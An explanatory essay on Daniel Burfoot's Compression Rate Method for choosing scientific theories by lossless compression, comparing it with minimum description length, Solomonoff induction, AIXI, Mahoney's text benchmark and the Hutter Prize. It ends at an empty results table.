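# Daniel Burfoot's compression method compared with minimum description length, Solomonoff induction and the Hutter Prize

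## What did Daniel Burfoot propose?

Daniel Burfoot, an independent researcher, set out the Compression Rate Method (CRM) in 2010 and 2011 as a procedure for choosing between scientific theories. Researchers turn each theory into a computer program for lossless compression, which encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can recover the original exactly. They run the programs on one large shared database and prefer the theory whose program and compressed data together take up the fewest bits. The method is related to older ideas such as the minimum description length principle in statistics and Solomonoff induction in the theory of prediction. It also closely resembles the Hutter Prize, a cash contest for compressing Wikipedia text.

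Burfoot came to the subject from robotics and machine learning. The CSAuthors bibliography page *Daniel Burfoot* lists seven works by him between 2006 and 2011, on topics such as automated planning and the learning of arm movements. One of them, a 2009 conference paper, has "Compression Rate Methodology" in its title. In 2010 he took the idea to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence (AI), where he opened a series with *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry* (2010). He added a second post on 20 May and *Significance of Compression Rate Method* (2010) on 30 May. He also released a paper, *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision* (2010), on 27 May. His fullest account is a draft book of April 2011, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science (Draft Version)*. He seems never to have finished it. Bayesian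 Investor's review, *science as compression* (2016), describes the draft as almost polished enough to publish and apparently abandoned.

In the book, Burfoot starts from the biophysicist John Platt, who argued in 1964 that some sciences move fast because their researchers quickly propose theories, test them and throw out the failures. Burfoot proposed his own method because he thought that computer vision, computational linguistics and AI in general had no such routine, and that this held them back more than weak mathematics or slow machines did.

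Most of the evidence in Burfoot's 2010 paper comes from computer vision. In image segmentation, the task of dividing a picture into its natural regions, different people divide the same photograph differently, and researchers had no standard way to score a program's answer against a human one. For edge detection, Burfoot cites a count by Shin and colleagues of 23 papers published between 1992 and 1998, none of which tested its method against known correct answers for real images. In one study, producing the correct answer for a single 512 by 512 pixel image took three to four hours of human work, and the study used only 40 images. Controlled experiments would not solve this problem, because photographing the same scene twice under the same light gives the same picture twice. Vision researchers could easily get large numbers of unlabelled images, and Burfoot wanted a test that could run on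 those.

### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

The test comes from information theory. The codelength of some data is the number of bits that a code spends on it. Claude Shannon, the founder of the field, proved that the best code for an outcome x of probability P(x) spends

L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

bits. An outcome of probability 1/2 therefore costs one bit, an outcome of probability 1/4 costs two, and an outcome of probability 1/8 costs three.

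Burfoot illustrates this with a million letters of DNA. There are four letters, so a plain code spends two bits on each and two million bits in all. Suppose, though, that A makes up half of the sequence, G a quarter, and C and T an eighth each. Now write A as 1, G as 01, T as 001 and C as 000. The average cost per letter becomes

½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits,

and the file shrinks by 250,000 bits. No codeword here is the beginning of another, so a decoder always knows where one letter stops and the next starts. That requirement makes short codes scarce. In any such code the sum of 2^−L(x) over all outcomes is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), and in the DNA code it is exactly 1. Nobody can shorten the code for one letter without lengthening the code for some other.

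The quarter of a bit saved on each letter measures knowledge of how common the letters are. Using the plain two-bit code amounts to assuming that all four are equally common. Of its two bits, 1.75 are unavoidable (the entropy of the sequence), and the other 0.25 result from that false assumption. Information theorists call this excess the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A better theory can reduce only the excess, so searching for shorter files is the same as searching for more accurate probabilities. The equivalence also holds in reverse, because any efficient code implies a probability of 2^−L(x) for each outcome x encoded in L(x) bits.

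Codelengths also provide a way to compare predictions of different kinds. Burfoot's fictional physicist, Sophie, predicts in class that a ball will stay in the air for 2 seconds. A student who calls himself a shaman predicts between 1 and 30 seconds. The ball lands after 2.134 seconds, and the shaman declares victory. Sophie replies that her number was really the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of, say, 0.3 seconds. If the shaman's range stands for an even spread of probability, and the timer reads to the millisecond, then encoding the observed time takes about 9.7 bits under her theory and 14.8 bits under his. His prediction was correct, but its codelength is longer because it spread the probability over a much wider range.

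### The steps of the method

In the 2010 paper the procedure has four steps. Burfoot's book expands them to seven:

1. Collect a vast database, T, about some phenomenon.
2. Name a current champion theory.
3. Study the data and work out a new theory, whether a small refinement or a complete departure.
4. Write the new theory as a compression program. If nobody can do so, the theory is not scientific.
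5. Add the length of the encoded database, L(T|f), to the length of the program itself, H[f].
6. Keep whichever theory has the lower total and drop the other.
7. Go back to step 3.

The total in step 5 is the net codelength. It appealed to Burfoot largely because it is easy to check. A journal editor only has to measure the files, run the decoder and confirm that the output matches the database bit for bit.

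A second story about Sophie shows why the program's size has to count. An explosion kills her experimental partner and destroys the only apparatus that can produce a certain quantum effect. She still has a theory and old data but can't test new predictions, so she writes the theory as a compressor, which shrinks the data from 8.7 × 10¹¹ bits to 3.3 × 10⁹. Rivals then publish a theory with a great many adjustable parameters and an encoded file of only 2.1 × 10⁹ bits. Their file is 1.2 × 10⁹ bits smaller than hers, but when Sophie downloads their program, she finds that it takes up 800 megabytes, or about 6.4 × 10⁹ bits.

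| | Encoded data (bits) | Program (bits) | Net codelength (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie's theory | 3.3 × 10⁹ | negligible | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| Rival theory | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁹ |

With the program included, the rival theory is more than two and a half times as long as hers. The rivals had moved information out of the data file and into the software. If the program weren't counted, anyone could go further and store the entire database in the decoder, then report an encoded file of almost no length. Counting the program also penalizes complexity, which helps guard against overfitting, the error of tuning a theory so closely to past data that it fails on new data.

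However, the verdict depends on how much data there is. The rival program's length is fixed, while its advantage of 1.2 × 10⁹ bits would recur with every further batch of the same size, provided its parameters had captured something real. The rival theory would draw level at a little under six times the original database, and after that it would win. Burfoot would presumably be content with this. In *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, he compares large-scale compression to car manufacture. A vast database justifies a complicated theory, just as making ten million cars justifies a factory that nobody would build to make one.

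The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the combined length of any working compressor and its encoded file is an upper bound on it. Burfoot describes the CRM as the search for tighter and tighter upper bounds.

Program length also depends on the programming language, so researchers might tilt the score by choosing a convenient one. Burfoot answers that a program written in one language will run in another once somebody adds a simulator of fixed length. He uses "vast" to describe a database far larger than any such simulator, so the added bits hardly affect the total. This works well when the margin between two theories is large, but theories whose totals differ by less than the simulator's length could change places when the language changes. For those cases, his simpler suggestion that a field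 fix one language in advance is more useful.

### Why compression requires facts about the data

It may still seem odd to treat file compression as a way of finding things out. Burfoot's argument for doing so starts from what he calls the No Free Lunch theorem of data compression: no lossless compressor can shorten strings on average over all strings of a given length. In symbols, for a string s that is equally likely to be any of the strings of N bits,

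E[L(s)] ≥ N.

No compressor can shorten every string, because there are too few short codes. For example, the sixteen strings of four bits cannot all have codes of fewer than four bits. A compressor that saves bits on some of these strings must add at least as many to others.

Yet PNG, a common lossless image format, reliably produces files 40 to 50 per cent smaller than a uniform encoding would. It can do this because the photographs people take are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a PNG encoder stores the differences between them, most of which are close to zero and get short codes. This does not save space on an image of random pixels, because neighbouring values there are unrelated.

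Burfoot concludes that nobody can prove by mathematics alone that an algorithm compresses well. One can prove only that it will shorten images if they have a certain property. Whether real images have that property is an empirical question, and a good compression result is evidence that they do. In *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, he therefore treats PNG as a very elementary hypothesis about visual reality and proposes that researchers test harder ones.

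The inference is sound, because a compressor that keeps working on new photographs must exploit some regularity in photographs. But the theorem doesn't limit what kind of regularity that is, and a person might not recognise it as an explanation.

Burfoot also acknowledges that a net codelength shows which of two theories is better, but not where the worse one went wrong. To find the errors, he suggests running the decoder on random bits to produce imitation data that people can inspect. For example, one of the imitation English words he generated from a statistical model of spelling was "sse", which is obviously wrong because English words do not begin with a double s.

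### What counts as science

Step 4 of the method contains Burfoot's answer to the problem of demarcation, the philosophical question of how to tell science from pseudoscience. Karl Popper's answer was falsifiability. A scientific theory must rule something out, and scientists must give the theory up if that thing occurs. Burfoot replaces this with the rule that a theory is scientific if and only if somebody can use it to build a compressor for a suitable database. He calls this kind of research "comperical", from "compression" and "empirical".

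The compression criterion is similar to Popper's falsifiability criterion. Because short codes are scarce, a compressor has to assign less probability to some outcomes in order to assign more to others. If the less probable outcomes then turn up in the data, the file grows instead of shrinking, and the theory behind the compressor has failed in the same way as a physical theory that makes a wrong prediction. A theory that shifts no probability cannot compress anything, and falls outside science for the same reason that an unfalsifiable theory does for Popper.

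Burfoot's criterion differs from Popper's in how it treats theories that are wrong but good. Under a strict reading of Popper, one clear failure is enough to reject a theory, so Newton's mechanics must be rejected. Burfoot thought this was plainly too harsh, since Newtonian physics still describes an enormous range of events very well. Net codelength allows for degrees, and a theory that compresses a database well still does so after a better theory appears. In the Sophie story, the bloated rival loses to Sophie's theory but still reduces the data to about one per cent of its raw size, which is vastly better than having no theory.

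A net codelength, such as 3.3 × 10⁹ bits, means little unless it can be compared with another for the same database. Burfoot acknowledges this but does not think it matters much in practice, because scientists are nearly always choosing between rival theories.

In *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, Burfoot also counts an English dictionary as a scientific theory by his criterion, alongside general relativity. Suppose a program has to encode the last word of a sentence about a man buying a bottle of something in a liquor store, and the word has five letters. Encoding it letter by letter, with every letter treated as equally likely, takes 5 × log₂ 26, or about 23.5 bits. With a list of 8,000 five-letter words, the program can encode the word's position in the list in about 13 bits, and in far fewer if it can also tell which words name drinks. General relativity takes few bits to state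 but difficult mathematics to use, whereas a dictionary takes a great many bits, all of which count towards the net codelength, but can be used by anyone who can read. Burfoot expected most theories of vision and language to be like the dictionary.

### The Reusability Hypothesis and the roadside camera

Burfoot's Reusability Hypothesis is the assumption that the concepts useful for compressing data are also useful for practical tasks. If it is false, good compressors might be useless for anything other than compression. Burfoot points out that physicists judge a theory by how well it describes a phenomenon, not by its usefulness, yet their theories turn out to be useful. Maxwell's work on electrodynamics, for example, led to many electronic devices. Burfoot argues that compression researchers should likewise focus only on compression and leave the applications to engineers.

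Burfoot's worked example is a fixed video camera beside a highway. The verge hardly changes, so nearly all the variation in the footage comes from passing cars. He goes through increasingly refined theories that would shorten the file. Cars are rigid and move smoothly, so a program can find a patch of moving pixels and project it forward into the next frame. Wheels look much alike, with dark rings around pale hubcaps, so the program can store a wheel's size and position and redraw it, which takes fewer bits than storing the pixels. The program can also use the fact that most car bodies have a single colour. Cars come in standard models, so a program that contains the shape of a 2009 Toyota Corolla can encode the model's name instead of its outline. When a refinement fails, for instance on a car painted in several colours, the program can fall back on the cruder method. Researchers would end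 up with software that can detect cars, track them and tell one model from another, and Burfoot expected the makers of robotic cars to want it.

He states the hypothesis in two directions. In *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, he says that abstractions useful in practice also help with compression. The example of the wheels makes that easy to believe. But the division of labour between scientists and engineers depends on the converse, that searching for short codes will turn up useful abstractions. In the book, Burfoot addresses this with the stronger claim that crude descriptions may compress a database somewhat, but theories built on real features of the world, such as "car" and "velocity", will achieve the shortest codelengths. This is a conjecture about how record-breaking compressors will work, and the No Free Lunch theorem does not support it. A program could conceivably set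 the record with millions of small statistical regularities, none of which an engineer could extract and use.

Burfoot acknowledged this danger in 2010, writing that if the best codelengths did not require such abstractions, the results of CRM research would be "of very dubious value". He also allowed that even roadside video might vary too much for anyone to make progress, or that the work might succeed but not be worth the resources it took. He judged these objections "plausible but not invincible", and gave no compression figures for the camera that might have helped to answer them.

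## How does the method relate to minimum description length, Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Statisticians had been adding the length of a model to the length of the encoded data for decades before Burfoot built a method on that sum. Chris Wallace and David Boulton did so in 1968 to sort data into classes, in work that grew into minimum message length (MML). Jorma Rissanen put forward the closely related principle of minimum description length (MDL) in 1978. In both, the statistician looks for the model M with the smallest value of

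L(M) + L(D|M).

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to specify the model, and L(D|M) = −log₂ P(D|M) is the number needed to encode the data D using the model. MML is openly Bayesian. A model with prior probability P(M) takes −log₂ P(M) bits to specify, so the shortest message comes from the model that is most probable given the data. Rissanen preferred codes that did not rest on anyone's prior beliefs.

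Burfoot's score, L(T|f) + H[f], has the same form, with a database T in place of D and a program f in place of M. In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Burfoot (2011) sets out the MDL rule and calls its total the net codelength. His example is a set of 100 numbers. A single bell curve describes them with two parameters, a mean and a variance. A sum of 100 extremely narrow bell curves, one centred on each number, fits them far better but would be useless for predicting the 101st. A statistician who looked only at P(D|M) would have to choose the sum. Under MDL, the message for the sum must also contain its 100 means and 100 variances, so the single curve has the shorter net codelength.

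A short total also gives some assurance that a rule will work on new data. Burfoot sketches a proof for rules that attach yes-or-no labels to objects. If a rule is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets 1,000 random examples right is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. With 1,000 candidate rules, the chance that any such rule gets every example right is therefore at most about 4 per cent. In terms of compression, naming one rule out of 1,000 takes 10 bits and replaces 1,000 bits of labels. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, naming the rule would take as many bits as the labels, and the proof would no longer give any assurance about new data.

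### From labels to raw data

Burfoot departs from this textbook use of MDL mainly in what he wants to compress. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "face" or "no face". In the MDL version of this task, the receiver already has the photographs and the sender transmits only the labels. A thousand yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits without a model, so a model that takes 1,000 bits or more to describe is never worth sending. Burfoot supposes a fairly successful case in which the model takes 200 bits and the encoded labels 500, a saving of 300. But a 200-bit model is only 25 bytes long, which is too short for a serious theory of faces.

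The photographs contain far more data than the labels. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up over 7 million bits, and Burfoot puts 100,000 such images at roughly 8 × 10¹¹ bits. A model of 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, would be far too large for the labels. For the images, it is well worth its size if it saves 10¹⁰ bits, or only 1.25 per cent of the total. He therefore proposes that researchers model the images first and look for the link with the labels afterwards.

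As evidence, Burfoot cites Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, who trained a neural network on raw images of handwritten digits before teaching it the labels, and slightly improved on the best earlier results. This supports the two-stage approach, but Burfoot notes that nobody could calculate explicit probabilities from their network. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether shorter codes go with better labelling.

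The MDL rule applies to any data D, not only to labels. Song-Chun Zhu and Alan Yuille, for example, used it in 1996 to divide images into regions. Burfoot's other change is to how the models arise. In the usual account of MDL, the sender and receiver agree on a class of models before any message passes between them. Under the CRM, anyone can submit any program that reproduces the database, and the record stands until somebody beats it. A researcher with a fixed class can quietly redesign it after a disappointing result without penalty, whereas a contestant's revisions become part of the program, whose length counts toward the score.

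### How much to leave open

A contestant still has to decide how much to fix in the program and how much to let it learn from the data. Burfoot works through this choice for an experiment that produces whole numbers x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probabilities

P(x) = (1 − e^−λ) e^−λx.

The rate λ controls how quickly the probabilities fall, and its true value is 2. A team of scientists that knows this can encode the results in about 0.661 bits per sample on average, while a team that wrongly guesses 3 needs about 0.751. A third team's program calculates the best rate from the data and writes it into a 64-bit header, which the decoder reads first.

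| Format | Bits per sample | Header (bits) | Total for 500 samples (bits) | Total for 1,000 samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 2 | 0.661 | 0 | 331 | 661 |
| Guessed rate of 3 | 0.751 | 0 | 376 | 751 |
| Rate stored in header | 0.661 | 64 | 395 | 725 |

The 64-bit header saves about 0.09 bits per sample compared with the wrong guess, so it makes up for its own length after about 714 samples. Burfoot gives 1,032 because he measured the saving with natural logarithms and the header in bits. His point still holds after the correction, and a shorter header would strengthen it. Storing the rate in eight bits would reduce the number of samples needed to about 90.

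The program can also do without a header. It starts with a guess and improves it as each sample arrives, while the decoder makes the same adjustments. MDL researchers call this universal coding. It compresses poorly at first but later comes close to the best possible rate.

Scientists who are less sure what form the data will take can choose a more flexible format. The header might say whether the data follow an exponential, Gaussian or Poisson distribution, for example, and then give the parameters. The most general format Burfoot describes is a programming language, which he calls "the ultimate meta-format". A sender who can transmit any program can switch to whatever other format suits the data, such as bzip2, by first sending the source code of its decoder. The decoder is sent only once, so Burfoot concedes that with enough data a programming language may well be the best choice. No algorithm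 can find the best program to send, because that would amount to computing the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict with all possible programs at once, instead of searching for the best one. Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction* describes the idea as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends it as a formal account of inductive reasoning in general. The reference list of Burfoot's book includes work by Wallace and Boulton, work by Rissanen, a textbook on Kolmogorov complexity and a book by Marcus Hutter, who funds the Hutter Prize, but nothing by Solomonoff.

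One way to write the mixture is

M(x) = Σ 2^−K(μ) μ(x).

M now stands for the mixture instead of a single model. The sum runs over every source of data μ that a program can simulate. μ(x) is the probability that the source's output begins with the string x, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. A source that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To predict the next bit, one compares M(x0) with M(x1), the totals for x followed by 0 and x followed by 1. Sources that gave the earlier bits low probability have little influence on the prediction.

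No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking logarithms gives, for every computable source μ,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the codelength of x under the mixture. The right side is the codelength of x under the true source, plus a fixed number of bits for describing that source. The right side is also the length of a two-part MDL code, so the mixture's codelength is no longer than that of the best two-part code of this form. For example, if a program for the exponential source took 500 bits, then after a million samples the mixture would have used at most 500 bits more than the roughly 661,000 that coding with the true source requires.

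### Does the No Free Lunch theorem rule out general compressors?

Burfoot thought the theorem showed that "no truly general compression algorithm can exist", and he concluded that researchers must study the particular data they want to compress.

Solomonoff's mixture is subject to the theorem that no compressor can shorten every string, but it is still general in a useful sense because its code comes within a fixed number of bits of the best specialised code for every computable source. Short codes are scarce, so at most one string in 2ᵏ can have a code that is k or more bits shorter than the string itself. No compressor can therefore save ten bits on more than about one string in a thousand. But this limit counts all strings equally, and nearly all strings have no pattern. Photographs and books come from a very different distribution, as Burfoot's discussion of PNG shows.

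In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter make a similar argument about learning from labelled examples. Researchers often used related No Free Lunch theorems to argue that a successful algorithm needs knowledge of its subject. Lattimore and Hutter reply that a universal bias, drawn from algorithmic information theory, could let one algorithm succeed "in all interesting problem domains". Hutter's student Legg had also answered a No Free Lunch objection in his thesis, pointing out that he did not treat all environments as equally likely.

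In practice, though, the mixture does not undermine Burfoot's programme. No algorithm can compute it, and the bound is useful only when K(μ) is small compared with the data. Burfoot lists some of what a perfect model of Facebook's photographs would have to contain, such as hairstyles, weddings, pets, the proportions of babies' heads and the fact that lips are usually red, not green. The shortest program for such a source might be billions of bits long, and the bound would be weak until the database was much larger than that.

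The CRM also counts every bit of this knowledge that specialists build into a program, so their advantage is in finding the program. A linguist who puts a dictionary and a grammar into a compressor has found, by reading and thinking, a program that a blind search through all programs would never reach in time. This saving in computing time is a good reason to study particular kinds of data, but it has nothing to do with the No Free Lunch theorem.

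In 2010, a commenter on Burfoot's *Significance of Compression Rate Method* argued that a general-purpose compressor needs only one empirical observation, that inputs are more likely than not to come from short programs. Its designer could then get impressive results "while ignoring the real world completely". Burfoot answered "Want to bet?" and added that science had made no real progress until people systematically checked their theories against data. The commenter replied that this was a question of mathematics, and that the designer could generate test data with short programs. The commenter was right in principle, but Burfoot's bet was reasonable for real photographs or text, because Solomonoff's bound does not guarantee impressive compression of them with any feasible amount of computing.

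He described the disagreement more carefully in an online discussion of Legg's thesis. He placed Hutter, Legg and others who sought general-purpose compressors on the "algorithmic" side. As he saw it, they assumed only that the world was computable and treated everything else as mathematics and algorithm design. His own "empirical" approach was to build separate compressors for text, images, speech and music, and he expected each to fail on the other kinds of data. This time he argued that general-purpose compressors were still far out of reach, which is a much stronger argument than the theorem.

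One participant objected that the crucial assumption was Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, rather than computability alone. K(μ) in the bound is finite for any computable μ, but it is small only if μ is also simple. Another objection was that facts about the data are not enough. Even somebody who knew the exact probability of every image would still have to work out what a given picture showed. To estimate the chance that there is an apple on a table, for example, they would have to add up the probabilities of an astronomical number of possible scenes.

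Burfoot disagreed with Hutter's side mostly about what to work on first. In the last chapter of his book, he expects early compressors to be highly specialised, but his ultimate goal is a compressor that adapts to new data and still performs as well as the specialised ones.

### When the programming language matters

Both K(μ) and Burfoot's score depend on the programming language. This matters for his claim that large databases make statistical inference objective. Two Bayesians who start from different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which critics of Bayesian statistics regard as a serious flaw. A compressor also implies a prior, because every code implies probabilities. Burfoot accepts this, but he argues that when the score includes the program's length, the prior amounts to little more than a choice of language, and that with enough data even this choice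 stops mattering.

His argument rests on the simulator's fixed length, which adds little to the total for a vast database. The ranking of two theories is less secure, because it depends on the difference between their totals. Suppose one theory beats another by g bits in language A, and the researchers then switch to language B. The winner's program may grow by up to the length of a simulator for A, and the loser's may shrink by up to the length of a simulator for B. The ranking is certain to survive only if g is greater than the two lengths combined. This condition also protects against a rigged language. If a language had a one-word command for printing the whole database, its simulator would have to contain the database and would therefore be enormously long.

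More data helps only if it widens the gap between the two theories. In the exponential example, the correct rate saves about 0.09 bits per sample compared with the wrong guess. If the two simulators came to 2 million bits together, the ranking would be safe after about 22 million samples. But if two theories predicted equally well and differed only in how briefly they could be stated, the gap would stay the same however large the database, and the choice of language could decide between them. In one passage of his 2010 paper, Burfoot claims only "near-objectivity" for the method, which is more accurate than the book's plain "objective".

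### What AIXI adds to prediction

Solomonoff's mixture only makes predictions. Hutter extended it to choosing actions in AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents as a mathematical model of a super-intelligent agent. *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008), the Swiss university's notice of Legg's thesis defence, describes AIXI as a merger of Solomonoff's model of prediction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of making a series of choices. At each step, the agent uses a Solomonoff-style mixture and its record of past actions, observations and rewards to estimate how likely each outcome of each possible action is. It then considers its best response to each outcome, and so on to the end of its planning period, and takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward. Like Solomonoff's mixture, AIXI cannot be computed by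 any algorithm.

In *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, Burfoot describes human decision-making as little more than inventing a plan, predicting its result and going ahead if the prediction looks good. He writes that all the "magic" comes from accurate prediction. A reader replied that a lot of magic was hidden in "invent a plan", since somebody has to think of a good plan before anyone can test it. The number of possible plans supports this objection. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a perfect predictor that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years to check them all.

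The CRM does not measure this ability. It also scores programs on a finished recording, whereas an agent must predict the results of actions it has not yet taken. A compressor could do very well on the roadside video without being able to predict how traffic would respond if somebody closed a lane.

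## How does it differ from Mahoney's benchmark and the Hutter Prize, and what have later results shown?

In May 2006, four years before Burfoot's first post, Matt Mahoney, a researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, was ranking programs by their net codelength on a shared file in his Large Text Compression Benchmark. That August, Marcus Hutter, whose interest came from Solomonoff induction and AIXI, started the Hutter Prize, which offered money for improvements. The text came from Wikipedia, at the suggestion of Jim Bowery, who helps run the prize.

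Mahoney's motive was AI. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he argued that a program able to compress text ideally could also pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ideal compression requires the true probability P(s) of every string s that people might write. Nobody can write P down, but people must know it implicitly, since they find "recognize speech" far more likely than "reckon eyes peach". A string can also be a whole conversation. If q is a conversation that ends in a question, and a is a possible answer, a machine that knows P can calculate

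P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q).

If P(qa) is a tenth of P(q), the machine gives answer a one time in ten. Its answers then follow the same distribution as a person's, so the judge cannot use them to tell the two apart. The derivation assumes that the judge and the human contestant have the same P. Mahoney thought that dropping this assumption would only help the machine, because judges expect people to differ.

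Mahoney answered the objection that people can hold conversations but can't compress files by arguing that people are good at the hard part of compression, judging what is likely. Compression also requires the decoder to reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly, which computers do easily but brains can't because they are noisy.

Mahoney based his target on Claude Shannon's 1950 experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Mahoney's simulations suggested about 1 bit, with another 0.25 or so for capitals and punctuation. The 2024 prize record works out at 0.89 bits per character, yet a model of that quality falls well short of human conversation, so 1 bit per character was never a usable pass mark. The result doesn't refute Mahoney, because his argument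 is about ideal compression and the Wikipedia file contains a lot of easily predicted markup. He also acknowledged that nobody had measured how well people could predict this file.

### The rules and the record

The benchmark uses enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 dump of English Wikipedia. The prize began with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes, because many home computers at the time could not handle more. In 2020, Hutter increased the file size, prize fund and computing limits tenfold.

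| | CRM | Mahoney's benchmark | Hutter Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A vast database on any phenomenon | enwik9 | enwik8 until 2020, then enwik9 |
| Score | Encoded data plus program | Encoded file plus zipped decompressor | Compressor plus self-extracting archive |
| Computing limits | None | None | About 50 hours, 10 GB of memory, no graphics processors (GPUs) |
| Reward | Champion theory | Place in the ranking | €5,000 for each 1 per cent |

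Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entry of size S that beats the previous record L earns

€500,000 × (L − S) / L,

provided the improvement is at least 1 per cent. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll cut the record from 112,578,322 bytes to 110,793,128 with a program called fx2-cmix, an improvement of 1.59 per cent that earned them €7,950. Theirs was still the latest record in April 2026 on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page. By August, an entrant had published a newer submission, *cmix-obias* (2026).

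In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter explains that he limited computing resources to reward ideas rather than spending. One of the most successful early contestants had no computer with a gigabyte of memory and had to cycle for about 20 minutes to reach one with half a gigabyte.

### Burfoot's objections

In an appendix to his book, Burfoot credits Mahoney as the first to advocate large-scale lossless compression and names the Hutter Prize as a strong influence. But he complains that Mahoney never clearly stated that compression and empirical science are equivalent. He also thinks Mahoney and Hutter both suffer from a "computer science mentality", the belief that a single all-purpose compressor could exist.

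Mahoney and Hutter used file size mainly to measure the intelligence of programs, whereas Burfoot used it to choose between theories of a phenomenon. Their positions are still close, since Mahoney described his rules as a way to accept proofs of tighter upper bounds on the file's Kolmogorov complexity, and Burfoot later described the CRM in almost the same terms.

Burfoot blamed the all-purpose ideal for both the kind of programs people entered and the choice of file. Most of the programs would also have worked well on music or source code, and few contestants seemed interested in writing a compressor specifically for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's text is full of XML tags, image links and web addresses, and he guessed that Mahoney had expected a clever program to deal with them automatically. Burfoot thought that if the text had been clean, contestants would have realised that a specialised text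 compressor is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text, and would have borrowed the methods of language researchers. To do that with the Wikipedia file, they would first have had to write thousands of lines of code for the formatting.

Mahoney had also chosen the text because many people had edited and corrected it and because it covered a vast body of knowledge. He listed its tags, user names and hidden links as faults, but argued that most real text has similar ones and that they follow simpler rules than English does. Hutter estimates that 75 per cent of enwik9 is clean text and reports that cleaner sources "didn't prove superior".

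Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2008) and the Hutter Prize rules both accept a program that fails on every file except the test file. Hutter had to answer the complaint that the prize encourages special-purpose compressors, which is the opposite of Burfoot's complaint. He replied that the major progress would come from programs that learn grammar from the text, not from people typing in thousands of rules. Mahoney agreed, saying that researchers had coded knowledge by hand for 50 years, including 22 on the Cyc project, and had always failed.

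They disagreed mainly in that Burfoot wanted researchers to study the data and write the regularities they found into a program, while Mahoney and Hutter wanted the program to learn the regularities itself.

### What the prize winners do

Most prize-winning programs descend from Mahoney's compressor, PAQ, which predicts a file one bit at a time. Many small models each estimate the probability p that the next bit is a 1. One model might use only the last three letters, and another the current word. A mixer then converts each estimate into ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum back into a probability.

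Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 that the next bit is 1, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If both weights are 1, the mixer in effect multiplies the odds and gets 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.93. A 1 then takes about 0.1 bits to encode, and a 0 takes nearly 3.9. After seeing the bit, the mixer raises the weights of the models that gave the actual bit a probability above one half and lowers the others. The decoder makes the same adjustments, so its weights match the encoder's. Knoll's cmix works in a similar way with a larger collection of models, including a small neural network.

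None of this is specific to English, so Burfoot was right that PAQ suited many kinds of data. But the winners since then have become much more specialised. The 2021 winner, Artemiy Margaritov's starlit, places related articles near each other and applies a word dictionary before compressing, according to the 2021 forum message *Re: HKCP Time*. The changes listed on the page for *fx2-cmix* (2024) include a new order of articles, a transformation written for Wikipedia, and simple language processing that sorts words by part of speech and reduces them to their stems.

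These programs contain knowledge of their data, as Burfoot wanted, but little that a linguist would call a theory of English. In his lecture slides *The Hutter Prize* (January 2026), Alex Fraser of the Technical University of Munich observes that winning systems often exploit XML structure, other formatting and the conventions of English Wikipedia. He also argues that a deep model of meaning would take more bits to include than it would save. His observation supports Burfoot's suspicion that the markup would distract contestants from language, but it is only an informed impression, because he doesn't count the bits saved by learning syntax, meaning or formatting. He adds that nobody knows which of these the winning systems are learning.

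Under the contest's fixed time limit, faster code also leads to better predictions, even if nobody has learned anything new about Wikipedia. The makers of cmix-obias report speeding up their program by 76 per cent and using the time saved to run a larger neural network. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), published on Gwern.net, compares the winners to heroic feats of low-level programming and finds that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. This lack of influence is a poor result for the Reusability Hypothesis, at least on a file of this size.

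### Neural networks that learn as they compress

Fabrice Bellard's nncp nevertheless brought language modelling to the benchmark, using a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The network predicts a stretch of text, the encoder uses the prediction to compress that stretch, and the network then trains on it. The decoder repeats the same training step by step, so the compressed file doesn't have to include the network's trained weights, the millions of numbers that store what it has learned. The format without a header in Burfoot's exponential example works the same way on a far smaller scale.

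In 2021, a version of nncp with 56 million weights beat cmix on enwik9 using a single GPU. By March 2026, a later version ranked first in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*.

| Program | Method | Total for enwik9 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
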